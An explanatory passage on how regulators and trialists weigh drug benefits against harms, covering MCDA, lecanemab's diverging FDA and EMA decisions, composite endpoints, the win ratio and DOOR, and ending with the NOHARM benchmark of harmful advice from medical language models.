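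Nixon, Dierig and colleagues (2013) compared MCDA with a simpler method, weighted net clinical benefit, in the same case. To calculate net clinical benefit, analysts count the events a drug prevents and those it causes, multiply each count by a weight for how bad the event is, and subtract the harms from the benefits. Comparing 520 relapses with 4 cases of PML is a calculation of this kind. The method only works for effects that researchers can count as events, whereas MCDA can also use a score on a memory test.

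IMI PROTECT's *What are the lessons learned?* notes that a broad definition of an outcome makes data easier to extract but weights harder to choose. "Serious infection", for example, covers both PML and a pneumonia from which the patient fully recovers, so no single weight is sensible for both.

Researchers can also ask patients directly how much risk they would accept. In a discrete choice experiment, patients choose repeatedly between pairs of imaginary treatments that differ in benefit and risk. From the choices, statisticians estimate how much patients value each feature. The highest risk that patients would accept for a benefit is then

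maximum acceptable risk = value of the benefit ÷ value lost per unit of risk

If patients value a benefit at 1.2 units and each added 1-in-1,000 risk of death at minus 0.4 units, they would on average accept a risk of up to 3 in 1,000 to get that benefit. *Multiple sclerosis*, a review of early treatment with powerful drugs, cites a study of this general kind. Patients in that study most wanted drugs that would improve their symptoms and prevent disability, and they would accept some risk of serious side effects to get them.

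To answer such questions well, patients need to understand small risks. *A systematic review to explore patients’ MS knowledge and MS risk knowledge* reports a survey in which 62% knew that PML is unlikely in the first year of natalizumab, but 52% underestimated the risk after two years. Someone who continues treatment because they think the risk is 1 in 1,000 has not shown that they would accept 4 in 1,000. Choice experiments partly avoid this problem by stating the risk, but patients don't face the consequences of their answers.

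### What regulators write down

Under EU law, regulators must refuse a drug whose benefit-risk balance is not favourable, but the law provides no formula for the balance. In 1998 the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences said it was frustrating that there was no tested way to combine benefit and risk data. Regulators explained their decisions very briefly. Kouroumalis (2017), in *EMA experience on the use of the B/R to the effect table*, gives the example of docetaxel, a cancer drug approved in 1995. The European committee said only that the clinical data were sufficient to support safety and efficacy.

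Both agencies now use a fixed format. In the FDA's framework, reviewers consider four subjects in turn: the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and ways to manage them. For each, they set out the evidence and its uncertainties, then state their conclusions and reasons. A final summary explains how these led to the decision. The disease and the existing treatments affect how much risk is acceptable.

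EMA's effects table lists a drug's main benefits and harms, along with the results for the drug and the comparator, the remaining uncertainties and references to the evidence. EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project Update on work package 5* (2014) gives an example for vandetanib, a thyroid cancer drug. Median progression-free survival was 30.5 months on the drug and 19.3 months on placebo, but severe diarrhoea occurred in 10.8% of patients on the drug and 2.0% on placebo, and serious heart-rhythm changes occurred in 13.4% and 1.0%, respectively.

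The effects table shows what the committee considered but contains no weights, so two readers can agree with every number in it and still reach opposite conclusions. In 2012 the project team's version also had a best and a worst value for each effect, so that assessors could judge the swing between them, but the version that EMA tested in 2014 left these values out.

### Lecanemab and the Clarity AD trial

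Lecanemab is an antibody that clears amyloid beta, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, by van Dyck, Swanson and colleagues, reports the main trial, Clarity AD. The trial randomly assigned 1,795 people with early disease to lecanemab or placebo every two weeks for 18 months. The primary endpoint was the change on the CDR-SB, a dementia scale from 0 to 18 on which higher scores are worse. Patients started at about 3.2.

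Scores worsened by 1.21 points on lecanemab and 1.66 on placebo. The difference of 0.45 points (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.67) is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is 2.5% of the whole scale but 27% of the decline on placebo.

The main harm is a group of changes on brain scans called amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA). ARIA-E is swelling, and ARIA-H is small bleeds or traces of blood. Most patients with either have no symptoms, but some have headaches, confusion or seizures, and a few have large bleeds. The risk depends heavily on a gene variant called ApoE4. The right half of the table excludes the 274 patients with two copies of the variant.

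| Outcome | All patients, lecanemab | All patients, placebo | One or no copy, lecanemab | One or no copy, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean worsening on the CDR-SB | 1.21 | 1.66 | 1.22 | 1.75 |
| Swelling on scans (ARIA-E) | 12.6% | 1.7% | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Small bleeds on scans (ARIA-H) | 16.9% | 8.9% | 12.9% | 6.8% |
| Brain bleed wider than 1 cm | 6 people | 2 people | 4 people | 2 people |

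Among patients with two copies, 33% had swelling on lecanemab and 4% on placebo, and lecanemab did not slow their decline on the CDR-SB.

### One trial, three decisions

The FDA granted lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023 because the drug cleared amyloid, and full approval that July based on Clarity AD. The agency required a prominent warning about ARIA and advised doctors to test for ApoE4 before treatment, but it let patients with two copies take the drug.

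EMA's committee recommended refusing approval of lecanemab in July 2024 because it judged that the small delay in decline did not outweigh the risk of serious harm (EMA, 2024). EMA's *Assessment report Leqembi* (2024) reports that the committee decided by consensus, and that an advisory group of neurologists and patients had agreed that the benefit was too small to matter to patients.

Eisai, the company that applied for approval, asked for a re-examination and proposed excluding people with two copies of ApoE4. In November 2024 the committee recommended approval for people with one copy or none. It also barred patients on anticoagulants from starting treatment and required a central register, a further safety study, and brain scans before treatment and before the 5th, 7th and 14th doses (EMA (2024)). This time 16 members signed a dissent.

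The exclusion changed the numbers only moderately. The excess of brain swelling over placebo fell from 10.9 to 7.6 percentage points, and the benefit rose from 0.45 to 0.53 points. The change looks much bigger in EMA's two effects tables, mostly because they count different things. The July table lists all swelling seen on scans, which affected 12.6% of patients on lecanemab. The November table lists only swelling with symptoms, which better reflects what patients experience and affected 1.6%. The July figure for swelling with symptoms was 2.8%.

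### Facts and weights

Some of the disagreement about lecanemab is about facts. The advisory group suspected that infusion reactions, which 26% of patients on lecanemab had, revealed who was taking the drug and so biased the CDR-SB, which relies partly on caregivers' reports. It also suspected that patients who were doing badly on lecanemab had dropped out. When the company assumed the worst outcomes for people who left, the benefit shrank to 0.25 points. Nobody knows whether repeated bleeds do lasting damage, or whether the benefit grows after 18 months, because there was no placebo group after that. Better studies could settle most of these questions.

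Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the trial's figures. If 1,000 people in the narrower group take lecanemab for 18 months, their scores worsen by half a point less on average than they would without it. About 76 more of them have swelling on a scan, 16 more have symptoms from it, and perhaps 3 more have a large brain bleed. The bleeding figure comes from only six cases. The advisory group's patient representatives didn't expect the benefit to change patients' lives significantly. In an Alzheimer's Association letter, doctors and researchers who treat the disease called the risk-benefit ratio reasonable.

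The advisers' main argument combines facts and weights. They cited research putting the smallest change that matters to a patient at 1 point on the CDR-SB for mild impairment and 1 to 2 points for mild dementia. The average benefit was 0.45 points, less than half of that. But that average could mean that everyone gains 0.45 points, or that 45 patients in 100 are spared a full point of decline and the rest gain nothing. Eisai's analyses, which the committee accepted in November, showed a 34% lower risk of moving to the next stage of the disease in the narrower group. This suggests that some patients would notice a benefit, but doesn't show how many.

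Eisai also expressed the benefit as time, estimating that patients on placebo reached the same level of decline about six months earlier than those on lecanemab. Half a year sounds like more than half a point on an 18-point scale, although both describe the same result. With a formal model, people would at least have to say how much they value moving from one end of the chosen scale to the other.

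The dissenters did not think the exclusion made enough difference. They wrote that the benefit was still limited and of uncertain relevance, that fatal cases had also occurred in the narrower group, and that no monitoring could fully prevent them. Three patients had died with ARIA or a large brain bleed while taking lecanemab in an extension of the trial. Two of them had two copies of ApoE4, and all three were also taking drugs against clots. In the randomized trial itself, six patients died on lecanemab and seven on placebo.

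The committee also changed what it counted. The advisory group considered repeated scans a clear burden on patients. In November the committee accepted that patients might take scans and genetic testing into account, but left both out of the benefit-risk assessment because they were not harms of the drug. Choosing the effects is the first step of MCDA, and leaving one out has the same result as giving it a weight of zero.

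If lecanemab does nothing for patients with two copies of ApoE4, no reasonable weights can justify the risk to them. The FDA and EMA must therefore disagree about the evidence, or about how certain a regulator needs to be before taking the choice away from patients. The evidence is thin because only 274 people in the trial had two copies. Some of the other memory and daily-living measures also slightly favoured lecanemab in this group.

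### Lecanemab since 2024

Before approving the drug, the European Commission asked the committee to look at newer safety data. The committee confirmed its opinion in February 2025, and the Commission authorised lecanemab on 15 April. In June, NICE, which advises the health service in England, did not recommend paying for it. According to Eisai (2025), NICE gave too much weight to costs and too little to benefits. Drug regulators normally leave cost out of the benefit-risk balance, so they can approve a drug that NICE does not recommend.

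Lecanemab treatment has become more convenient in the United States. Eisai announced in July 2026 that patients can start with injections under the skin instead of infusions (*FDA Approves LEQEMBI IQLIK® (lecanemab-irmb) Subcutaneous Injection as an Initiation Dose*, 2026).

The newer evidence of benefit is weaker than the trial's. In Eisai's *LEQEMBI(R) Real-World LEADER Study Presented at AAIC(R) 2026* (2026), 76% of 432 American patients stayed at the same stage of the disease over an average of 17 months, and 7% improved. The study had no untreated group for comparison, and many patients on placebo would also have stayed at the same stage. It also included only people who had received at least seven infusions, which excludes anyone who stopped in the first three months, when swelling is common.

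### Explicit weights or judgement

Supporters of explicit weights can point to the lecanemab decision. Sixteen members of the committee disagreed with the majority, but without weights it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement came from valuing the benefit differently and how much from doubting the data. Weights would also let regulators check whether they treat similar drugs consistently, and recalculate the balance when new safety data arrive. EMA's project team found the method practical. Each group of four to six assessors built a model of a real drug in less than a day, and on average the assessors rated the exercise above their usual process on all 20 questions. Those ratings don't show whether the method led to better decisions.

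The team thought the framework alone, without numbers, would often be enough, and recommended full models mainly for contentious cases in which the balance between benefits and harms could tip either way. In those cases, a small change in the weights reverses the result, so people can use a model to see why they disagree but not to determine who is right. Someone who already favours a drug can also choose weights that produce a favourable result.

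Numbers can also make a guess look like a measurement. In the team's illustrative table for belimumab, a lupus drug, one row covers the potential for tumours and rare infections. Assessors scored this row by judgement, giving placebo 100 and the higher dose 0, but the table presents it in the same format as results measured in trials. In a written judgement, assessors can say plainly that nobody knows how large such a risk is.

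Patients also differ, so no single set of weights is correct for all of them. In a presentation published by EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the drug industry, Deborah Ashby asked whether analysts should collect preferences in advance or give each decision-maker tools to explore their own. A regulator that refuses a drug applies one set of weights to everybody, while one that approves it lets patients and doctors use their own. Approval respects these differences, but it depends on patients understanding the risks. About half of the surveyed natalizumab patients underestimated their risk, and people taking lecanemab already have trouble with memory and thinking.

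## Rivaroxaban, tafamidis and antibiotics, benefit and harm in one outcome

The committee that judged lecanemab weighed benefit and harm after the trial, using average results that didn't show how the two combined in individual patients. Hamasaki, He and colleagues (2025), in *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research*, give the hypothetical example of a drug that helps 50 of 100 patients and causes an equally important harm in 50. If the same 50 patients experience both, nobody is better off overall, but if the harm falls on the other 50, the drug is worth having, provided doctors can work out who will benefit.

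Researchers can avoid this problem by giving each patient a single outcome that covers both benefit and harm. To do this, they have to decide before the trial starts how to weigh a bleed against a stroke, or a side effect against a cure.

### COMPASS and its net clinical benefit

The simplest single outcome is a composite endpoint, which a patient reaches by having any one of several events. *Rivaroxaban with or without Aspirin in Stable Cardiovascular Disease* reports COMPASS, a trial in 27,395 people with stable disease of the arteries. Patients took rivaroxaban, which blocks factor Xa as apixaban does, at a low dose with aspirin or a higher dose alone, or they took aspirin alone. The trial stopped early, after an average of 23 months, because the combination was clearly preventing cardiovascular events. Compared with aspirin alone, the higher dose of rivaroxaban alone didn't significantly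 reduce these events and caused more bleeding.

| Outcome | Rivaroxaban and aspirin (9,152 patients) | Aspirin alone (9,126 patients) | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, stroke or heart attack | 379 (4.1%) | 496 (5.4%) | 0.76 (0.66–0.86) |
| Major bleeding | 288 (3.1%) | 170 (1.9%) | 1.70 (1.40–2.05) |
| Net clinical benefit outcome | 431 (4.7%) | 534 (5.9%) | 0.80 (0.70–0.91) |
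| Death from any cause | 313 (3.4%) | 378 (4.1%) | 0.82 (0.71–0.96) |

Despite its name, the net clinical benefit outcome counts patients who had at least one bad event, so a ratio below 1 favours the combination. The events are the three in the first row, plus fatal bleeding and symptomatic bleeding into a critical organ, such as the brain.

The net outcome accounts for very little of the harm, even though the result looks like a clear net benefit. It leaves out 210 of the 288 patients who had a major bleed on the combination. Bleeding added only 52 patients to the combination's total (431 − 379) and 38 to aspirin's (534 − 496), so the net outcome is close to the efficacy endpoint.

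Steffel, Eikelboom and colleagues (2020), in *The COMPASS Trial*, also tried counting every major bleed. The hazard ratio rose from 0.80 to 0.99 (interval 0.89 to 1.11), and the advantage disappeared, because the combination prevented 117 cardiovascular events and caused 118 major bleeds, as the table shows. Steffel and colleagues object that many of these bleeds were fairly mild. At regulators' request, COMPASS had counted as major any bleed that took a patient to hospital, even without an overnight stay, and the usual definition would have excluded about a third of these bleeds.

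Neither count is satisfactory, because the first leaves out a gut bleed that needs a transfusion and the second gives it the same weight as a death. The reduction in deaths is better evidence that the combination does more good than harm, although that reduction missed the strict significance threshold for secondary outcomes.

The balance also improved over time. For every 1,000 patients, about 4 fewer had reached the net outcome on the combination than on aspirin after one year, 14 fewer after two years and 20 fewer after 30 months. The extra bleeding came mostly in the first year, while the benefit kept growing. Steffel and colleagues infer that stopping the trial early made the long-term balance look worse than it is. But stopping early may also have exaggerated the benefit, and COMPASS excluded people at high risk of bleeding. *Long-Term Antithrombotic Therapy After Percutaneous Coronary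 Intervention*, a 2026 review, still treats the trade-off with bleeding as the main consideration in choosing patients for the combination.

### When a bleed counts as much as a death

Counting events of different severity equally can make a drug look better even when more people die on it. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 people in each group, 20 people die on the drug and 40 others have a bleed, while 10 die on the older treatment and 70 others have a bleed. The composite outcome counts 60 events on the drug and 80 on the older treatment, a reduction of a quarter, although twice as many people died on the drug.

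Composite endpoints usually count only each patient's first event, which is often the milder one. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* (Pocock, Gregson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of EMPEROR-Preserved, a trial of the heart failure drug empagliflozin. The trial's primary endpoint was cardiovascular death or admission for heart failure. The analysis left out 148 cardiovascular deaths, about a third of the total, because those patients had already been admitted for heart failure.

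One response is to give each kind of event a weight. Dechartres, Albaladejo and colleagues (2011), in *Delphi-Consensus Weights for Ischemic and Bleeding Events*, asked French cardiologists and anaesthetists to rate the severity of clots and bleeds, showed them the group's ratings, and asked them to rate the events again. The researchers fixed death at 10. A stroke or brain bleed with severe disability scored 9, a bleed needing at least three units of blood scored 5, and a bleed that only prolonged the hospital stay scored 3.

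If the bleeds in the invented trial all needed transfusions, the weighted totals are

drug: 20 × 10 + 40 × 5 = 400

older treatment: 10 × 10 + 70 × 5 = 450

and the drug still looks better. If the bleeds only prolonged hospital stays, the totals are 320 and 310, and it looks slightly worse. The drug causes 10 more deaths and prevents 30 bleeds, so the verdict changes when a bleed counts for a third of a death.

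These weights imply that doctors should accept one death to prevent two transfusions, which few would do. The panel members rated how severe each event was, but nobody asked them which trade-offs between events they would accept. The same mistake can occur when setting weights in decision analysis. The panel included no patients and only 32 of the 70 experts invited.

Other panels have produced very different numbers. *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research* describes an analysis in which a death counts 1.0, a stroke 0.47 and a heart attack 0.38. Each patient starts with a weight of 1, which falls to 0.53 after a stroke, so a later death still counts. Dechartres's panel rated even a stroke without lasting symptoms 6 out of 10, and a heart attack 7 or 9 depending on whether it caused heart failure.

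For drugs that prevent strokes, researchers often use a simpler sum. *A net clinical benefit analysis of warfarin and aspirin on stroke* calculates

net clinical benefit = ischaemic strokes prevented − 1.5 × brain bleeds caused

and repeats the calculation with weights of 1 and 2. In COMPASS, 64 fewer patients had an ischaemic stroke on the combination and 4 more had bleeding inside the skull, which gives 64 − 1.5 × 4 = 58. With a weight of 2 it is 56, so the choice hardly matters. But the formula leaves out 75 additional patients with major bleeding in the gut.

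*Net Clinical Benefit of Left Atrial Appendage Occlusion After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, another 2026 review, calls such weights value judgements and recommends publishing the unweighted result, the weighted result and the results for a range of plausible weights. According to Pocock and colleagues, most trials have not used weights because it is difficult to agree on them.

### The win ratio in nine pairs

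With the win ratio, researchers rank the outcomes by importance instead of assigning them weights. They compare every treated patient with every control patient on the most important outcome, usually death, and move to the next outcome only if the two are tied. A pair is a win if the treated patient did better and a loss if the control patient did.

win ratio = wins ÷ losses

In this invented trial, researchers follow three treated patients and three controls for 30 months and compare them first on survival and then on hospital admissions.

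| | Control: alive, one admission | Control: dead at month 10 | Control: dead at month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated: alive, no admissions | Win | Win | Win |
| Treated: alive, two admissions | Loss | Win | Win |
| Treated: dead at month 20 | Loss | Win | Loss |

There are 6 wins and 3 losses, so the win ratio is 2. Survival decided seven of the nine pairs, and admissions decided the other two, both involving the control patient who survived. The treated patient who died at month 20 wins against the control who died at month 10, whereas the two would be equal in a simple count of deaths.

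In 1999 Dianne Finkelstein and David Schoenfeld published a test based on such pairs, but it produced only a p-value, not an estimate of the effect's size. *The win ratio* (Wang, Ariti and colleagues, 2011) proposed the ratio, preferably calculated from pairs of patients with similar risks. Most trials now compare all possible pairs. Statisticians call the wider family of methods generalized pairwise comparisons. Its usual result is the net benefit, or win difference, the share of wins minus the share of losses. Here that is 6/9 − 3/9, or 33 percentage points.

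### Tafamidis and the missing side effects

Tafamidis treats a disease in which misfolded transthyretin protein builds up in the heart and makes it fail. The ATTR-ACT trial randomly assigned 441 patients to tafamidis or placebo for 30 months. Pfizer, which funded the trial, compared patients first on death from any cause and then on the number of cardiovascular hospital admissions. The win ratio was 1.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.26 to 2.29.

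The separate results for deaths and admissions agree with the combined result. On tafamidis, 29.5% of patients died, compared with 42.9% on placebo, and patients averaged 0.48 cardiovascular admissions a year, compared with 0.70. But the sickest patients were admitted more often on tafamidis than on placebo. The investigators suggested that these patients lived longer with severe disease and so had more time to be admitted. The win ratio suits this situation because a patient who outlives another wins the pair however many admissions they have.

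But the hierarchy contained no side effects. ATTR-ACT's ratio combined two benefits, and it counted a side effect only if it killed someone or caused a cardiovascular admission. If tafamidis had caused severe liver damage that led to neither, the ratio would still have been 1.70. The investigators reported adverse events separately and found them similar in both groups, so the omission caused no problem here.

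Researchers can put side effects into the hierarchy. *The Win Ratio at the Design Stage of Clinical Trials* (2025) gives an example that ranks death first, admission second and the total number of adverse events third. Side effects then matter only in pairs tied on death and admission. A plain total also counts three colds as worse than one seizure.

The choice of outcomes also makes it hard to compare ratios between trials. *Efficacy and Safety of Acoramidis in Transthyretin Amyloid Cardiomyopathy* reports a ratio of 1.8 for a later drug for the same disease, from 63.7% wins and 35.9% losses. That trial added two steps to the hierarchy, a blood marker of strain on the heart and the distance a patient could walk in six minutes. According to Pocock and colleagues, the blood marker accounted for more than half of the difference between wins and losses, and the ratio was 1.5 when only deaths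 and admissions were counted. They add that the investigators changed the hierarchy twice during the trial. Comparing 1.8 with 1.70 therefore doesn't show which drug is better.

### Ranking cure, complications and side effects

Desirability of outcome ranking (DOOR) was designed to include harm from the start. Researchers place each patient in one of a few categories, usually three to six, that describe the patient's whole outcome. They then estimate the probability that a randomly chosen patient on one treatment did better than a randomly chosen patient on the other, counting ties as half:

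DOOR probability = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ all pairs

The nine pairs above have 6 wins and no ties, so the probability is 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67. A probability of 0.5 means neither treatment has the advantage.

Hamasaki and colleagues applied the method to a trial of two antibiotics, doripenem and levofloxacin, for complicated urinary tract infections. They counted three bad events short of death: failure to cure the infection, complications of the infection, and serious adverse events. Clinicians in an earlier survey had considered these about equally important and thought having several was worse than having one.

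| Outcome | Doripenem (374 patients) | Levofloxacin (374 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Alive, none of the three events | 263 (70.3%) | 253 (67.6%) |
| Alive, one event | 93 (24.9%) | 111 (29.7%) |
| Alive, two events | 16 (4.3%) | 9 (2.4%) |
| Alive, three events | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Dead | 1 (0.3%) | 0 |

These figures make 139,876 pairs of patients. The doripenem patient had the better outcome in 32,769 pairs, the worse outcome in 30,100 and an equal outcome in 77,007, which gives a DOOR probability of 51.0%. The confidence interval runs from 47.6% to 54.3%, so the trial doesn't show that either antibiotic leads to better outcomes overall.

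The drugs differ more when each type of event is counted separately. If 1,000 patients took doripenem instead of levofloxacin, about 86 fewer would fail to be cured, but 48 more would have infectious complications, 29 more would have serious adverse events and 3 more would die. (The last figure comes from a single death.) The cure results significantly favour doripenem, and the complications significantly favour levofloxacin. In a trial that measured only cure, doripenem would have come out ahead. The DOOR analysis finds almost no overall difference because the gain in cures and the extra harms are about the same size and count equally.

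Small effects in the same direction can also add up. In a trial of the antiviral remdesivir for COVID-19, patients on the drug had slightly fewer deaths, fewer serious adverse events and less need for mechanical ventilation. Hamasaki and colleagues found that none of these differences was significant, but the DOOR probability was 53.3%, with an interval from 50.8% to 55.9%. They did both analyses after the trials had finished, so neither is as strong as a planned result.

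A DOOR analysis measures benefit and harm in the same group, everyone who was randomized, but this dilutes the side effects.

### Partial credit

Ranks don't show how far apart the categories are. With partial-credit scoring, researchers give each category a score, with 100 for the best outcome, 0 for death and values in between for the rest. They then compare the average scores, much as cancer researchers compare doses by their mean utility.

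For the two antibiotics, suppose a patient with two events scores 50 and a patient with three scores 20. If a patient with one event scores 60, doripenem is ahead by 0.7 points. If that patient scores 90, levofloxacin is ahead by the same amount. The lead switches at 75. Someone who thinks any bad event is a serious loss should favour doripenem, because more of its patients had none, while someone who thinks one event is tolerable should favour levofloxacin, because fewer of its patients had two. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

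Hamasaki and colleagues recommend showing the result for every combination of grades, so that doctors and patients can look up their own. *Ceftazidime-avibactam as monotherapy or in combination for targeted treatment* does something similar on a small scale, comparing three grading schemes. Among 123 intensive-care patients, after adjustment for differences between patients, fewer died when they received a second antibiotic (20.4% against 29.8%), but more relapsed (9.7% against 2.6%). The difference between the treatments was largest, at 9.4 points, under the scheme that placed most value on survival, but it wasn't significant under any of the three.

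### Ties and the length of follow-up

The win ratio ignores ties, which *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* (Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra, 2023) lists among its faults. If a drug wins 60 pairs in every 100 and loses 30, its win ratio is 2. If it wins 2 and loses 1, with 97 ties, its ratio is also 2, but hardly anyone has benefited. The net benefit is 30 percentage points in the first case and 1 in the second, and the DOOR probabilities are 65% and 50.5%.

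In the EMPEROR-Preserved trial, about 76% of pairs tied, because most patients neither died of heart disease nor went into hospital with heart failure. Pocock and colleagues calculate a win ratio of 1.25, but the difference between wins and losses was only two or three percentage points. They recommend always reporting that difference beside the ratio. *A Continuous-Weighted Win Ratio for Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (2026) uses mainly the net benefit and treats the ratio as optional.

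The length of the trial also affects the result. Suppose the invented trial had ended at month 22, after all the admissions had happened, and the control patient who died at month 24 had never been admitted. That patient would now count as alive with no admissions. The pair with the healthiest treated patient becomes a tie, and the pair with the twice-admitted patient becomes a loss. The total is now 4 wins, 4 losses and 1 tie, so ending the trial eight months earlier has lowered the win ratio from 2.0 to 1.0.

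*Priority-Standardized Net Benefit* (2026) explains that an outcome low in the hierarchy counts only in pairs of patients who are tied on every outcome above it. The number of such pairs depends on how rare the higher-ranked events are and how long patients stay in the trial. The result may therefore depend mostly on admissions or symptoms in a short trial and mostly on deaths in a longer trial of the same drug, even though both trials rank the outcomes in the same order.

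Patients also leave trials at different times. Analysts usually compare each pair of patients only over the period when both were under observation, as *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* does. This is fair to both patients but discards information, such as a death after the other patient has left. *Probabilistic Win Ratio Method For Hierarchical Composite Endpoints With Coarsened Outcomes* (2026) instead estimates the chances of a win, loss or tie when the data are incomplete. That uses more of the data, but the result depends on a statistical model.

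### Small gains and disputed rankings

A DOOR analysis can favor the treatment with more deaths, even though it ranks death as the worst outcome. In antibiotic trials, researchers sometimes break DOOR ties by length of treatment, because shorter courses generally do more to limit antibiotic resistance. *Beyond Accuracy*, a review of infectious disease tests, calls this the most common tie-breaker. Suppose that 4% of patients die on a short course and 2% on a long one, and everyone else is cured. Without the tie-breaker, the short course has a DOOR probability of 49%. With it, the short course wins every pair in which both patients survive, and the probability rises to 96%.

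The tie-breaker doesn't always matter so much. *Combination of Antistaphylococcal β-Lactam With Standard Therapy Compared to Standard Therapy Alone* reanalysed a trial of adding a second antibiotic to treat a bloodstream infection. The probability of a worse outcome with the second antibiotic was 54.5%, and breaking ties by treatment duration raised it only to 55.3%.

Two heart trials had positive results mainly because of minor outcomes. TRILUMINATE compared a repair of a leaking heart valve with drug treatment in 350 patients, and its win ratio of 1.48 favoured the repair. Pocock and colleagues broke the win difference down into 0.8 points from death or valve surgery, minus 3.0 from admissions and 14.4 from patients' own ratings of their health. The patients knew whether they had had the repair, which could have improved their ratings. In DAPA-MI, a trial of dapagliflozin after heart attacks,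 an analysis of seven ranked outcomes gave a significant win ratio of 1.34, mostly because patients lost weight. The drug had no detectable effect on the original endpoint of cardiovascular death or admission for heart failure.

A single figure can also hide harm to some patients. In RELIEVE-HF, a trial of an implanted heart shunt, the overall ratio of 0.89 did not differ significantly from 1. But in patients whose hearts pumped more strongly, the ratio was 0.70, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.92.

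Supporters of these methods reply that nobody should publish the combined figure alone. Pocock and colleagues show wins and losses at every level, and Hamasaki and colleagues require a separate analysis of each component. Separate results would have exposed the problems in TRILUMINATE and DAPA-MI, and would show that deaths doubled with the short antibiotic course. Partial credit also helps. If death earns 0 and cure earns 100 regardless of treatment length, the short course scores 96 and the long one 98.

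People may also disagree about how to order the outcomes. *Development of a Desirability of Outcome Ranking (DOOR)* describes focus groups in which 24 clinicians, 30 patients and 8 parents each ranked ten outcomes of skin infections. *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies* (2026) offers a method that doesn't require agreement. Before anyone looks at which patients received the drug, researchers list every order that seems clinically reasonable and every reasonable threshold for calling a difference a win. They then report the smallest net benefit that any of these produces. If it is clearly above zero, the drug is better under every listed order and threshold, so the disagreement doesn't affect the conclusion. If it isn't, the researchers still have to argue about values, which becomes more likely as they list more rankings.

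### What regulators accept

FDA's objection to ratings of global usefulness is that very different drugs can score the same. This also applies to DOOR, as the nearly equal results for doripenem and levofloxacin show. DOOR does replace a doctor's overall impression with categories that researchers define in advance, and readers can check the components. But FDA's advice to keep separate efficacy and safety endpoints alongside a combined one still makes sense.

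The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences now recommends much the same arrangement. Hamasaki and colleagues report that, in recent guidance, the council asks researchers to define a DOOR endpoint in the trial protocol alongside the usual endpoints, and to publish all the results. The council advises regulators and companies but cannot approve drugs.

Regulators are working with an American research network on antibiotic resistance to develop DOOR outcomes for four common types of infection. For one of these, infections inside the abdomen, *Development and Analysis of a Novel DOOR Endpoint for Complicated Intra-abdominal Infections* used data on 5,473 patients from ten trials that companies had submitted to the FDA. Regulators asked whether a DOOR outcome could give priority to efficacy or to safety, and the researchers made versions of each kind.

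Regulators have also encouraged the win ratio in at least one heart trial, of selatogrel, a drug that patients take themselves when they suspect a heart attack. Pocock and colleagues describe an outcome with six ranks, from death to no heart attack, none of which covers side effects. They say the usual alternative would have required assuming that the drug has the same relative effect at every rank.

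Cure has remained the standard test for approving an antibiotic. Aronin, Dunne and colleagues (2023), in *Desirability of Outcome Ranking (DOOR)*, describe a trial of sulopenem, an antibiotic made by their employer, Iterum Therapeutics. By the FDA's definition, treatment succeeded in 85.5% of patients on sulopenem and 90.2% on the older drug, ertapenem. The confidence interval extended to a success rate 10.3 points lower for sulopenem, so the trial missed its 10-point non-inferiority margin by 0.3 points. The company then applied DOOR to the same trial. A sponsor that has narrowly missed its endpoint has an obvious reason to look for another way to score the patients, so a DOOR analysis is much more convincing if the categories were fixed before the results were known.

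## Medical language models, with harmful advice counted apart from accuracy

Medical advice is probably the use of AI most like a drug, because it can help or injure the patient who follows it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that one in five American physicians routinely asks a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for second opinions. Most tests of these models measure accuracy, for example on exam questions. But a model can name the right disease and still recommend a drug that is dangerous for the patient. Wu and colleagues, most of them at Stanford and Harvard, built a benchmark called NOHARM to measure harm directly.

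### From a doctor's question to a harm rating

The cases in NOHARM come from real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. The researchers started with 16,399 consultations, picked 149 candidates and kept 100, ten in each of ten specialties. Every specialist who reviewed a case had to approve it.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma wants to continue a cancer drug after a severe reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and urgently referring her to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

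The researchers asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions of what a doctor might do in each case, then merged the results into 4,249 possible actions. Three doctors independently rated each action from 1 to 9. One end of the scale is for actions that could severely harm the patient if taken, and the other is for actions that could severely harm the patient if omitted. Actions in the middle are uncertain, and neither taking nor omitting them counts as harmful.

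An error counts as severe only if all three raters called it severe. If each rater has an 80% chance of recognising a severe harm, all three will recognise it only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), so NOHARM probably undercounts severe errors. It also misses dangerous suggestions that aren't on its list of actions, much as a drug trial misses side effects that nobody asks about.

### How often the advice was dangerous

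The first version of NOHARM tested 31 models. The best made at least one severe error in about 9% of cases and the worst in 22%. In a revised version, with models tested up to June 2026, the rates ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%.

For comparison, the researchers scored a program that recommends only reassurance. It made a severe error in 29% of cases in the first version and 37% in the second, which shows that the scoring changed and the two ranges aren't directly comparable. Still, the best model's severe error rate fell from about 30% of that program's rate to about 8% of it, so the best models have probably become much safer.

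Wu and colleagues also report a number needed to harm, which ranges from 4.5 for the worst model to 11.5 for the best. They calculate it from the share of cases with a severe error, not from the difference between two groups. Compared with doing nothing, even the worst model in the first version prevented a severe error in about 1 case in 16, and the best did so in 1 in 5.

The study's conclusion that doing nothing was more harmful than every model depends on whether harm is counted by cases or by errors. Doing nothing led to 29 severe errors across the 100 cases, while the two weakest models made about 40 each. Those models went wrong in fewer cases but made more errors in each of those cases.

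A doctor would rarely do nothing, so ten internists also worked through 30 of the cases without AI. On safety, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the internists, and the weakest scored 19.2 points lower.

### Harm by omission

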